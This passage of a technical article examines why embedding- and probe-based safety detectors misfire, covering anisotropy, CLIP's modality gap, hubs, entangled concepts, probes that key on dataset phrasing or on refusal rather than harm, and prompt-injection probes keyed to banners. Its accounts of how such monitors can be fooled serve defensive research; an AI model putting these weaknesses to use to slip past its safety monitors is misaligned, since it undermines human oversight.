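The right-hand side, s, is the mean's share of the squared length. If |μ|² = 3 and σ² = 1, then s = 0.75, and two unrelated inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Subtracting μ from both embeddings lowers their expected similarity to about 0.

If the inputs are related, so that u and v have a cosine of r, the full vectors have a cosine of about s + (1 − s)r. In the example, a pair with r = 0.2 scores 0.80 and a pair with r = 0.6 scores 0.90. Adding the mean doesn't change the order of the pairs or the AUC, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag practically everything.

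The order can change if the individual parts differ in length. Suppose the concept vector and a forbidden input both have individual parts of length 1, with r = 0.3 between them. The forbidden input scores 0.825. A permitted input with r = 0, whose individual part has a squared length of only 0.2, scores 0.84. The permitted input ranks higher only because it lies closer to the mean. After the mean is subtracted, the forbidden input scores 0.3 and the permitted input scores 0.

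### From word vectors to rogue dimensions

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found both causes in word2vec, GloVe and other collections that give each word one fixed vector. The length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors, or roughly 3% to 25% in squared length. After they subtracted the mean, a handful of the 300 directions still held much of the variation, and the top two largely tracked how common a word was. Removing the mean and the top two or three directions brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons.

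Language models turned out to be much more uneven. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this unevenness, or anisotropy, as the average cosine between randomly chosen words in different contexts. In OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh recommends subtracting this baseline from other cosines. If random words average 0.99, for example, two words with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair.

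Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the effect to one to five coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, another language model of that period, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero. When they deleted the top coordinate and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. Rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, cosine similarity mostly measured these dimensions, even though removing them barely changed the model's predictions.

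A large but constant coordinate only raises similarity scores, while one that varies a lot can reverse their order. Suppose the first of three coordinates has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 5, and the other two have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The concept vector is (10, 1, 1), but only the last two coordinates encode the concept.

| Input | Cosine | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviations |
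|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: (2, 1, 1) | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.53 |
| Permitted: (12, −1, −1) | 0.97 | 0.75 | −0.53 |

Centring, or subtracting the mean, makes the result worse here because the first coordinate still dominates. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, puts the inputs in the right order. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in most of the real models they tested but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, while standardising helped almost everywhere.

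Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates, so that the data vary equally in every direction. Like standardising, it magnifies directions with little variation, some of which may be mostly noise. Both methods need a sample of typical inputs to estimate the means and variances.

Some distortions depend on the words themselves. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou et al. (2022) found that cosine similarity in BERT, an older Google model, understates how similar frequent words are compared with human judgements. They attribute this to how often the words occurred in the training data.

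### When other measures beat cosine

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how much this matters across a wider range of models. The experiment covered 19 encoders, from a sentence model with 22 million parameters to language models with 7 billion, and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs: three with graded similarity ratings, two that mark paraphrases, and two that mark whether one sentence implies the other. Parupudi scored every pair with 19 similarity measures that have no parameters to fit, then computed the rank correlation between scores and labels. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure orders the pairs exactly as the labels do.

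Parupudi also calculated the share of each encoder's total variance that lay in its most variable coordinate. The nine encoders with a share above 1% count as crowded, and the other ten count as well spread. On the crowded encoders, the best alternative beat cosine's baseline of 0.324 by an average of 0.055. On the well-spread encoders, it beat a baseline of 0.602 by 0.001.

The most successful alternative to cosine similarity replaces each number in a vector with its rank among the vector's other numbers, then correlates the ranks. A coordinate of 180 counts only as the largest, no matter how far it exceeds the others. On its own, this measure gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, gained 0.028. Several other measures were nearly equivalent to cosine, including the angle between the vectors, which always gives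 the same ranking.

Models with more of their variance in the top coordinate gained more (rank correlation 0.86, linear correlation 0.95). Without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate, the linear correlation is 0.91. Model size didn't explain the gain well, since two models with 7 billion parameters gained 0.067 and 0.004. Differences in vector length didn't explain it either, since scaling all vectors to length 1 left the gain almost unchanged.

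To test the cause more directly, Parupudi removed the directions with the most variance. On the crowded encoders, removing the top ten raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, presumably because those directions carried useful information.

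These figures suggest that repairing the space works better than changing the measure. The best alternative measure reached about 0.379 on the unrepaired crowded encoders, while plain cosine reached 0.417 after the repair. That is still far below the well-spread group's 0.602, probably in large part because most of the crowded encoders are plain language models that were never trained to place similar sentences together.

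A selection of Parupudi's measurements shows why the average cosine of random pairs is a poor test of whether cosine will rank inputs well:

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the top coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

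Unrelated sentences have higher cosine similarity in E5-large than in Qwen2.5-7B, yet E5-large is among the models for which hardly any alternative improved on cosine. A large mean vector shared by its embeddings would produce this high baseline. A threshold of 0.6 is below the average similarity of unrelated pairs in E5-large and far above it in all-mpnet-base, so a developer who switches between the two models has to reset the threshold.

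Contrastive training usually produces a well-spread space, but E5-Mistral-7B's space is slightly crowded despite this training, and a multilingual version of BERT has a well-spread space without it. Measuring the variance is therefore safer than relying on how a model was trained.

Parupudi compared short, mostly English sentences with each other and did not test concept vectors or forbidden requests, so the results are indirect evidence about detectors. They do cover the step that a cosine detector depends on, which is ranking pairs correctly.

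### The gap between images and captions

CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, so its embedding space has two means. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions and found that the mean image embedding and the mean caption embedding were 0.82 apart, in a space where every vector has length 1. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between random pairs of image embeddings and 0.51 between random pairs of text embeddings.

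These figures are enough to estimate the average cosine between an image and an unrelated text. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine within a large group equals the squared length of the group's mean. Writing m for the mean image and t for the mean text,

|m − t|² = |m|² + |t|² − 2 m · t

0.67 ≈ 0.47 + 0.51 − 2 m · t

which gives m · t ≈ 0.15. This is only a rough estimate, because the numbers come from separate experiments. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) measured an average of 0.20 and found that the scores of matching and non-matching pairs overlap heavily. Even if an image's individual part pointed in exactly the same direction as its caption's, the same figures would put their cosine at only about 0.66.

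Liang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to initialisation. Each randomly initialised encoder puts its outputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders produce different cones. Training then keeps the cones apart. When the team started a small CLIP model with almost no gap (0.04), training widened it to 0.75. CLIP's loss depends only on differences between cosines, so closing the gap does little by itself to lower the loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because the gap appeared even after the experimenters had eliminated the other suspected causes. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes a pronounced gap as common in models like CLIP.

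The gap also makes scores hard to compare across concepts. Write a picture as m + u, where u is what distinguishes it from the average picture. Its score for a concept vector c is

(m + u) · c = m · c + u · c

The first term is the same for every picture but differs between concepts. Suppose a detector uses a threshold of 0.19 for two concepts, and the average picture scores 0.12 on the first and 0.20 on the second. The detector then flags the average picture for the second concept, but doesn't flag a picture that scores 0.06 above average on the first. Separate thresholds for each concept, like those in the Stable Diffusion checker, can correct for this.

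Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues (2024), in *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification*, observed such differences in CLIP detectors that accept a picture if its cosine similarity with one label is high enough. On photographs of plants and animals, broad labels such as "Plants" had lower similarity with matching pictures than species names did. A policy category such as "violence" may similarly need a lower threshold than a specific act.

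Bendou and colleagues also tried replacing the single fixed threshold for all labels with the picture's similarity to labels that a language model had suggested as easily confused with the target. The average F1 score fell from 78.8 to 66.2. Averaging the two thresholds gave 79.6. Comparison with alternatives cancels some unwanted variation, but a picture of something else entirely can still be closer to the target than to any alternative.

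Low scores also leave only a small gap between right and wrong descriptions. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) examined a cutoff of 0.3 for judging whether a caption fits a picture. A factual description of an astronaut's portrait scored 0.28 and failed, while a conspiracy theory about Barack Obama scored above 0.3 with his official portrait.

Simply moving the two groups together can do more harm than good. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, shifted images and texts towards each other along the line between their means. If g = m − t is the difference between the means and α is the size of the shift, the score of a concept c changes by −α g · c plus terms that are the same for every concept, so the shift favours some concepts over others. On ten image datasets, a small shift helped, but larger ones concentrated the predictions on a few classes. The number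 of correct predictions that became wrong rose from 1,556 at the best setting to 33,804 at the worst, where on average five classes per dataset received 67% of these new errors.

Centring images and texts separately avoids this particular bias. But if a filter has its own threshold for each concept, subtracting m from every picture only lowers all scores for c by m · c, and the developer could get the same result by adjusting the threshold. The ranking of pictures changes only if the filter also rescales the centred vectors to length 1.

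### Cosines that training does not determine

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They analyse simple recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a learned user vector and a learned item vector. Stretching a coordinate in every user vector and shrinking it by the same factor in every item vector changes the cosines between items but none of the predictions. Park and colleagues found the same freedom in language models.

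Training allows this rescaling if it penalizes large values only in the products of the user and item vectors. In one version of the model, an allowed choice of scales gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, although the system still makes the same recommendations. If training penalizes large values in the user and item vectors separately, only one set of cosines is possible. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of meaning.

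Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different penalties, but they do not show this.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem disappears if training uses vectors of length 1, as CLIP's does. Rescaling a coordinate would then change the vectors' lengths, so they would no longer be 1. Bouhsine's proof overlooks cases where these changes cancel out, but such cases are very unlikely with thousands of varied embeddings. Bouhsine concedes that scaling vectors to length 1 only after training does not help, because the arbitrary scales have already affected their directions.

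The reply does not apply to activations, because language models don't learn them under such a constraint. It also shows only that training determines the cosines, which can still be a poor measure of meaning, as the crowding in E5-Mistral-7B illustrates.

### Hubs

In a space with many dimensions, random points tend to be almost equally far apart. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. Most are around 25, and none is below 20. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest can therefore be the nearest neighbour of a great many others without being particularly close to any of them. Such a point is called a hub, and a point that is not among any other point's nearest neighbours is called an antihub.

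Hubs are common in real embeddings. *GICDM* (2026) looked for them in several image encoders by listing each picture's five nearest neighbours. In the least affected case, the most frequent 1% of pictures appeared in these lists more than four times as often as average, and 10% never appeared. *NeighborRetr* (2025) points out that some hubs in image search are legitimate, because a picture can genuinely match many texts.

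Hubs cause the most trouble for detectors that compare an input with stored examples. A forbidden example that is a hub will be near many permitted inputs, and one that is an antihub will contribute almost nothing to detection.

Averaging forbidden examples can also produce a hub. In the earlier example, where the mean μ has three quarters of the squared length, two unrelated inputs have a similarity of 0.75 with each other. When a developer averages many forbidden examples, their individual parts partly cancel, and the average moves towards μ. If it reached μ, every input would have a similarity of about √0.75, or 0.87, with it. Subtracting μ first leaves only what the forbidden examples have in common.

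*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the remedies for hubness into centring, which spreads the points more evenly, and scaling, which adjusts the scores of individual targets to counteract hubs. Sato and colleagues tried a scaling method on CLIP. It roughly halved the accuracy lost to excessive shifting, but accuracy still tended to be lower when predictions were concentrated on fewer classes.

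### Poor ranking or a badly placed threshold

A detector that flags half of all permitted inputs may rank them badly or may just have its threshold in the wrong place. The AUC on labelled examples distinguishes the two. If it is high, the developer can move the threshold, but if it is low, no threshold will work well and the developer has to change the vectors, the measure or the concept vector. Parupudi's results show that the scale of the scores is easy to correct. Fitting one order-preserving curve to each measure's scores reduced the differences between the measures' calibration errors by a factor of 20.

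The main problem for cosine filters on well-spread embedding models is choosing a threshold. The same is true of CLIP filters, which usually need a separate threshold for each concept. Anisotropy is most harmful to detectors that apply plain cosine similarity to a language model's activations, because a few coordinates can determine the ranking and training may not have constrained the angles between activations.

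A difference of class means is still vulnerable to coordinates with high variance. Logistic regression can learn to give these coordinates little weight. It can also compensate for arbitrary scales, because a coordinate that is 10 times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same score. With few examples and a penalty on large weights, it compensates only partly, which is a good reason to standardise activations before training a probe.

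## When a forbidden concept overlaps with permitted ones

A permitted input can lie close to the vector for a forbidden concept. For example, a detector for cyberattack requests may respond to any discussion of network security. This problem is called entanglement. The vectors of two concepts overlap, so a score for one also responds to the other. Moving a threshold or standardising the activations can correct a badly scaled space, but neither helps with entanglement. Entanglement contradicts the third premise, that what lies near the vector is the forbidden concept and not something correlated with it.

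Such false matches have three main causes. The model may represent the two concepts along overlapping directions. The training examples may contain both concepts together, so that the developer's vector mixes them even if the model represents them separately. Or the rule may depend on the purpose or context of a request, while the vector captures only its subject. Better training examples can fix a vector that mixes the concepts, but they can't give the detector information about who is making a request.

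### Two concepts with a cosine of 0.5

Let a and b be vectors of length 1 for a forbidden concept A and a permitted concept B, with a · b = 0.5. An input that contains p units of A and q units of B has the activation x = pa + qb, so its score on A's vector is

x · a = p + 0.5q

Two units of concept A produce a score of 2, and so do four units of concept B. If A is cyberattacks and B is network security, a harmless lecture dense with security content gets the same score as a short request for an attack, and no threshold can separate them.

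The developer can remove B's direction by subtracting the part of a that lies along b:

a′ = a − (a · b) b = a − 0.5b

Now a′ · b = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a′ · a = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

| Input | Score on a | Score on a′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units of A | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 units of B | 2 | 0 |
| 2 units of A and 4 units of B | 4 | 1.5 |

The false match is gone, but each unit of A now scores only 0.75. If the activations contain equal random noise in every direction, the noise in the score also shrinks, because a′ is only 0.87 times as long as a. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore drops by only 13%.

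For a cosine of c, the detector keeps 1 − c² of the score and √(1 − c²) of the signal-to-noise ratio. At a cosine of 0.93, as between CLIP's vectors for a naked person and a naked child, it would keep only 14% of the score and 37% of the ratio. The losses from several permitted neighbours add up. If four neighbours are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.4 with A, only 1 − 4 × 0.16 = 0.36 of the score per unit remains.

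Switching to cosine similarity helps only when an input contains just one of the concepts. Any amount of B alone has a cosine of 0.5 with a, so it is not flagged at a threshold of 0.8. But one unit of A mixed with four units of B has a cosine of 0.65, which is also below the threshold, so the detector misses A.

### Superposition

A space with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents them with directions that are only nearly at right angles. Each active feature then adds a little to the scores of the others, which is tolerable as long as few are active at once.

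For example, a network can represent three features in a plane as directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that replaces negative numbers with zero recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two are both active at that strength, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel and every score is 0.

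Interference is much weaker with more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. An unrelated concept with an overlap of +0.016 would need about 128 units to score 2 on A's vector. A thousand unrelated concepts with one unit each would together shift the score by about 0.5, because most of their contributions cancel.

The cosine of 0.5 in the worked example is 32 times the typical chance value. Real activations occupy fewer directions, which makes chance overlaps larger, but an overlap of 0.5 would still usually mean that the two concepts are related in meaning or occur in similar texts. Superposition alone should therefore produce mostly background noise. Permitted inputs related to the forbidden concept are the most likely to cause false alarms.

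### Cleaner neurons and overlapping activations

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that researchers had overestimated this mixing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata thinks much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that branch out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Image networks with less room developed neurons for broader concepts,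 such as one for all cars, rather than combining unrelated concepts in one neuron. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, though some are mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

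In the main reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell. This result is relevant to how many neurons a researcher would have to read, but it doesn't test the 90% estimate.

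Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't make probes reliable, because most probes read the activation to which all the neurons add their outputs, rather than individual neurons. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, so 458,752 of these vectors share a space of 4,096 dimensions. They can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has a clear function.

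A neuron can also have one clear function that is useless for enforcing a policy. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in text about the John who wrote one of the Gospels. By their measure it contributes a single concept, but a cybersecurity filter that relied on it would also flag text about the Gospel writer.

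The findings do make it more attractive to build detectors directly from neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than trained classifiers. However, a developer can inspect what each chosen neuron responds to, which is hard with a probe whose weights are spread over 4,096 numbers.

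### Surface patterns in the training data

A detector can confuse two concepts that the model represents separately if they occur together in the dataset. Suppose a and b are now at right angles, every forbidden training example contains two units of each, and the permitted examples contain neither. The difference between the class means is 2a + 2b. A permitted input with four units of B scores 8 on this vector, the same as a typical forbidden example. The Stable Diffusion checker blocked harmless swimsuit pictures of one politician, probably because of similar associations in the web pages that CLIP learned from.

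Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in probes that detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the last-layer activation of each prompt's final token in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The harmful prompts came from public safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from general collections of instructions and questions. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same datasets.

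Wang and colleagues then tried the same task with naive Bayes, a simple classifier, using only counts of words and short phrases. It reached 84% to 100%, and usually more than 95%. The harmful and harmless datasets therefore differ so much in wording that a probe could do well on them without detecting harm. This doesn't prove the probes relied on wording, so the team ran a more direct test.

The researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful prompt and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also paraphrased these harmless prompts, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. So the phrasing of the benchmark prompts was enough to trigger the probes. Trigger words also had an effect, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts,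 such as the one about killing a Python process.

The probes also transferred badly to other datasets. They recognised at most 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a benchmark they weren't trained on, and in one case recognised none. Wang and colleagues report accuracy here rather than AUC, so a badly placed decision boundary may explain part of the failure.

They conclude that probes inherently learn surface patterns, because logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewritten prompts. The conclusion would be stronger if they had also trained a probe with rewritten prompts among its harmless examples, because without them nothing in the training data penalised a probe for relying on phrasing. Some of the rewritten prompts may also be strange, because the instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacements that sound like the original, such as "lauder clothes" for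 "launder money". A careful reader might suspect a disguised request.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right about at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset. The researchers infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But these figures are for the original datasets, where word counts can also separate safe prompts from harmful ones, so they don't show how the models would have judged the request about bread.

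The same doubt applies to other probes trained on generic harmless examples. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports high accuracy for 55 separate kinds of harm. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts of one kind and ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. A probe could score well by recognising what Alpaca prompts look like.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

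In most training sets, the harmful requests are also the ones that the model is about to refuse, so a vector built from them may represent refusal instead of harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

How the activations grouped depended on which token the researchers read. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to harmful requests it refused, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, the same requests lay closer to harmless requests the model accepted, so the activations grouped by the model's decision. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only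 about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations made models refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would separate the two. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous on its own, because the model could also be using "No" to refuse. A request to make a bomb is more informative. Adding the refusal direction produced "No", which in this test means that the request is harmless, whereas a direction that represented harm should have pushed the answer toward "Certainly".

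A probe that reads the last token of the prompt, like Wang and colleagues' probes, may therefore partly detect refusal. That would make it a poor safeguard, because it would work best on requests the model already refuses and worst on harmful ones it accepts. It would also flag harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that these requests lie among the clusters of accepted ones, which suggests that the activations contain the information needed to correct these mistakes.

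Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness clusters to build a detector called Latent Guard, which is unrelated to the prompt filter of the same name for image generators. On harmful prompts that use persuasion to get past a model's refusals, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model. They also found that the harmfulness direction varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did. A single vector for "harmful" may therefore fit some categories much better than others, even when it comes from the right token.

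### Negation and word order in CLIP

Opposite meanings can overlap in a model's embeddings. CLIP, for example, gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* by asking models to choose the correct one of four descriptions of a picture. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named what the picture contained, and 3% when it named what was missing.

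CLIP scored below the 25% expected from guessing because some wrong options deny something that is in the image. For a picture of a dog, a model that ignores "not" will choose "This image does not include a dog" over the correct "This image does not include a cat" because the picture shows a dog. Larger models did no better, even with seven times as many parameters.

This is likely because people usually caption what a picture shows, and the model learns from those captions. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions in such training data contain negation. A filter's developer therefore can't make an exception to a concept by adding it to the description. The embedding of "nudity, but not in a medical illustration" may be closer to medical nudity than the embedding of "nudity" is. A prompt filter built on plain CLIP text embeddings could also flag "a beach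 with no naked people".

Word order raises a similar problem. If a text's embedding were the sum of its words' vectors, "a man attacks a dog" and "a dog attacks a man" would have the same embedding. CLIP isn't quite that simple, but Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that it relies on a similar shortcut. NegCLIP, a version other researchers trained to handle sentence structure better, scored 28.6% on negation questions about another set of photographs, below the original CLIP's 39.2%. Training for one aspect of grammar evidently didn't carry over to negation.

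Training on millions of captions with natural negations raised CLIP's score from 39.2% to 54.4%, with little loss in ordinary image search. That is still far too low for a filter that depends on exceptions. ConCLIP, which learned negation from fixed templates, separated negated captions from affirmative ones but gave "no dog" and "no car" almost the same embedding. A text-only sentence encoder kept both the object and the negation distinct, so embeddings can represent negation if training encourages it.

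### Requests on one subject with different purposes

Many rules permit a subject and forbid certain uses of it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on pairs of requests with the same topic and similar framing, in which one asks for something harmful and the other for something legitimate. The harmful request can score higher than its partner while the scores still overlap across pairs. Invented numbers show why this defeats a detector with one threshold:

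| Subject | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 9 | 7 |
| Malware | 6 | 4 |
| Lock-picking | 3 | 1 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, but its AUC over all the requests is only 0.67, because the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in six of the nine comparisons. A threshold of 2 catches all three harmful requests but also flags two of the three harmless ones, while a threshold of 8 flags no harmless requests but misses two harmful ones. The score mixes the danger of the subject with the harmfulness of the request. Setting separate thresholds of 8, 5 and 2 for the three subjects would separate all the harmful requests from the harmless ones, but the system would first have to identify the subject, and it would need examples of harmful and harmless requests for each subject.

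A security researcher testing a filter may paste in the same harmful instructions as an attacker. Identical prompts produce identical activations and scores. If 2 of every 100 people who send that prompt intend harm, a detector that reads only the prompt must flag all 100 or none of them, no matter how good its concept vector is. Information about the user's account or the surrounding conversation could help separate harmful users from the rest, although users can lie about their purpose. *The Entanglement Wall* therefore limits its test to the action that a request expresses, excluding real intent and authorisation.

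### Matched pairs and hard negatives

The usual way to break a correlation in the training data is to add examples that lack it. In the dataset where every forbidden example contained 2a + 2b, a developer could write a harmless counterpart to each, with the same two units of B and no A. The difference of means would then be 2a, with no B component.

This works completely only if the model represents A and B at right angles. If a and b have a cosine of 0.5, the vector a still gives each unit of B a score of 0.5. Logistic regression can correct this too, provided that the amount of B varies within both classes. On normally distributed data its weight vector is C⁻¹ times the difference of means. Suppose the activations have noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the amount of B varies with a standard deviation of 2. Then

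C⁻¹a = a − 0.4b

Each unit of A scores 0.8 and each unit of B scores 0.1. Four units of B now score 0.4, compared with 1.6 for two units of A. Hard negatives, such as harmless questions about security, provide this variation, and the developer doesn't have to find B's direction first.

*AASE* (2026) describes probes trained on matched pairs to separate safety-relevant signals from topic and style. They reached an AUC of 1.00 with Gemma-2-9B, and at least 0.88 with every model on a test of attacks against AI agents. These are good results, but any accidental difference between the two members of a pair can also produce a high AUC.

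In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, for example, probes had to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent reads. Some of the attacks appeared in a banner over a web page, and the clean version had no banner. A banner of scrambled, meaningless text could produce as high an AUC as the malicious one, and the probes were unreliable at distinguishing the two kinds of banner directly. The clean version therefore needs its own harmless banner, and someone has to think of that before the probe learns to rely on the difference. For attacks in the page's text, a baseline that used just four numbers of metadata scored at or near the maximum.

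### Erasing a permitted concept

If a developer has labelled examples of B, concept erasure can remove it from the activations before the detector sees them. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does this with a single formula. Let δ be the difference between the average activation with B and the average without it, μ the average of all activations and C their covariance matrix. With w = C⁻¹δ, LEACE replaces each activation x with

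x′ = x − [ w · (x − μ) / (w · δ) ] δ

The bracket estimates how much B the input contains compared with the average, and the subtraction moves the activation back along δ by that amount. Afterwards, the average activation is the same for inputs with and without B. No linear classifier can then predict B better with the activation than without it, at least on data like those used to fit the formula. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations.

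The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier four-point example, which a polynomial probe can solve but a linear one can't, the two classes already have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing.

How well erasure works also depends on the labels. If most of the security texts in the sample are attack requests, δ contains some of A, and removing δ weakens the signal that the detector uses. Where two concepts overlap in the model, erasing one also removes part of the other, as in the worked example. Erasure may be more useful for diagnosing what a detector relies on. If a cyberattack detector's AUC on varied test data falls sharply after B is erased, the detector was probably relying on security vocabulary or subject matter.

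### Control tasks and text-only baselines

A probe can do well on a task just because it has many adjustable weights. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. In a control task, each word gets a random label, so the same kind of probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. If a probe is 97% accurate on the real task and 90% on the control, only 7 points of its accuracy are hard to explain by memorisation.

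Another control replaces the trained model with one whose weights are random. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probing and several other methods can produce plausible results on such models. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain scan analysis found responses to social situations in a dead fish. A model with random weights still preserves information about which words it received, so a probe on it can work much like a word counter. If that probe detects "harmfulness" as well as the probe on the trained model does, the trained model's result is no evidence that training gave it a concept of harm.

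Text-only baselines test the same suspicion with less effort. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares its probes with a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs. It also scores each attack against a matched clean version and records how often the detectors flag harmless text that resembles an attack. This comparison is much stricter than the one by Wang and colleagues, who tested their word counter and probes only on datasets that differed in wording throughout. If both methods do equally well on such data, the result reveals little about which cues a probe uses, so it is more informative to compare them on examples that can't be classified by their words alone.

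Each dataset also has a recognisable style, and a random split puts that style in both the training and the test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses 18 datasets and holds out each one in turn, so a probe can't benefit from learning the style of the dataset it is tested on.

A probe must outperform a word counter to be useful, but that test is not demanding. Tsatsos's probes passed it and still flagged many harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

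## Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

The fourth premise, that a threshold set on test data produces the same error rates in use, is often false, even when the detector still ranks inputs well. The failure can be hard to notice because forbidden requests are usually so rare that a detector could miss all of them and its total number of alarms would hardly change.

### What a high AUC leaves open

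The AUC counts every pair of a forbidden and a permitted input equally, but a service can only use thresholds that very few permitted inputs exceed. Suppose the scores of permitted inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of forbidden inputs have mean d and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random forbidden score and a random permitted one then has mean d and standard deviation √2. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function and t the threshold,

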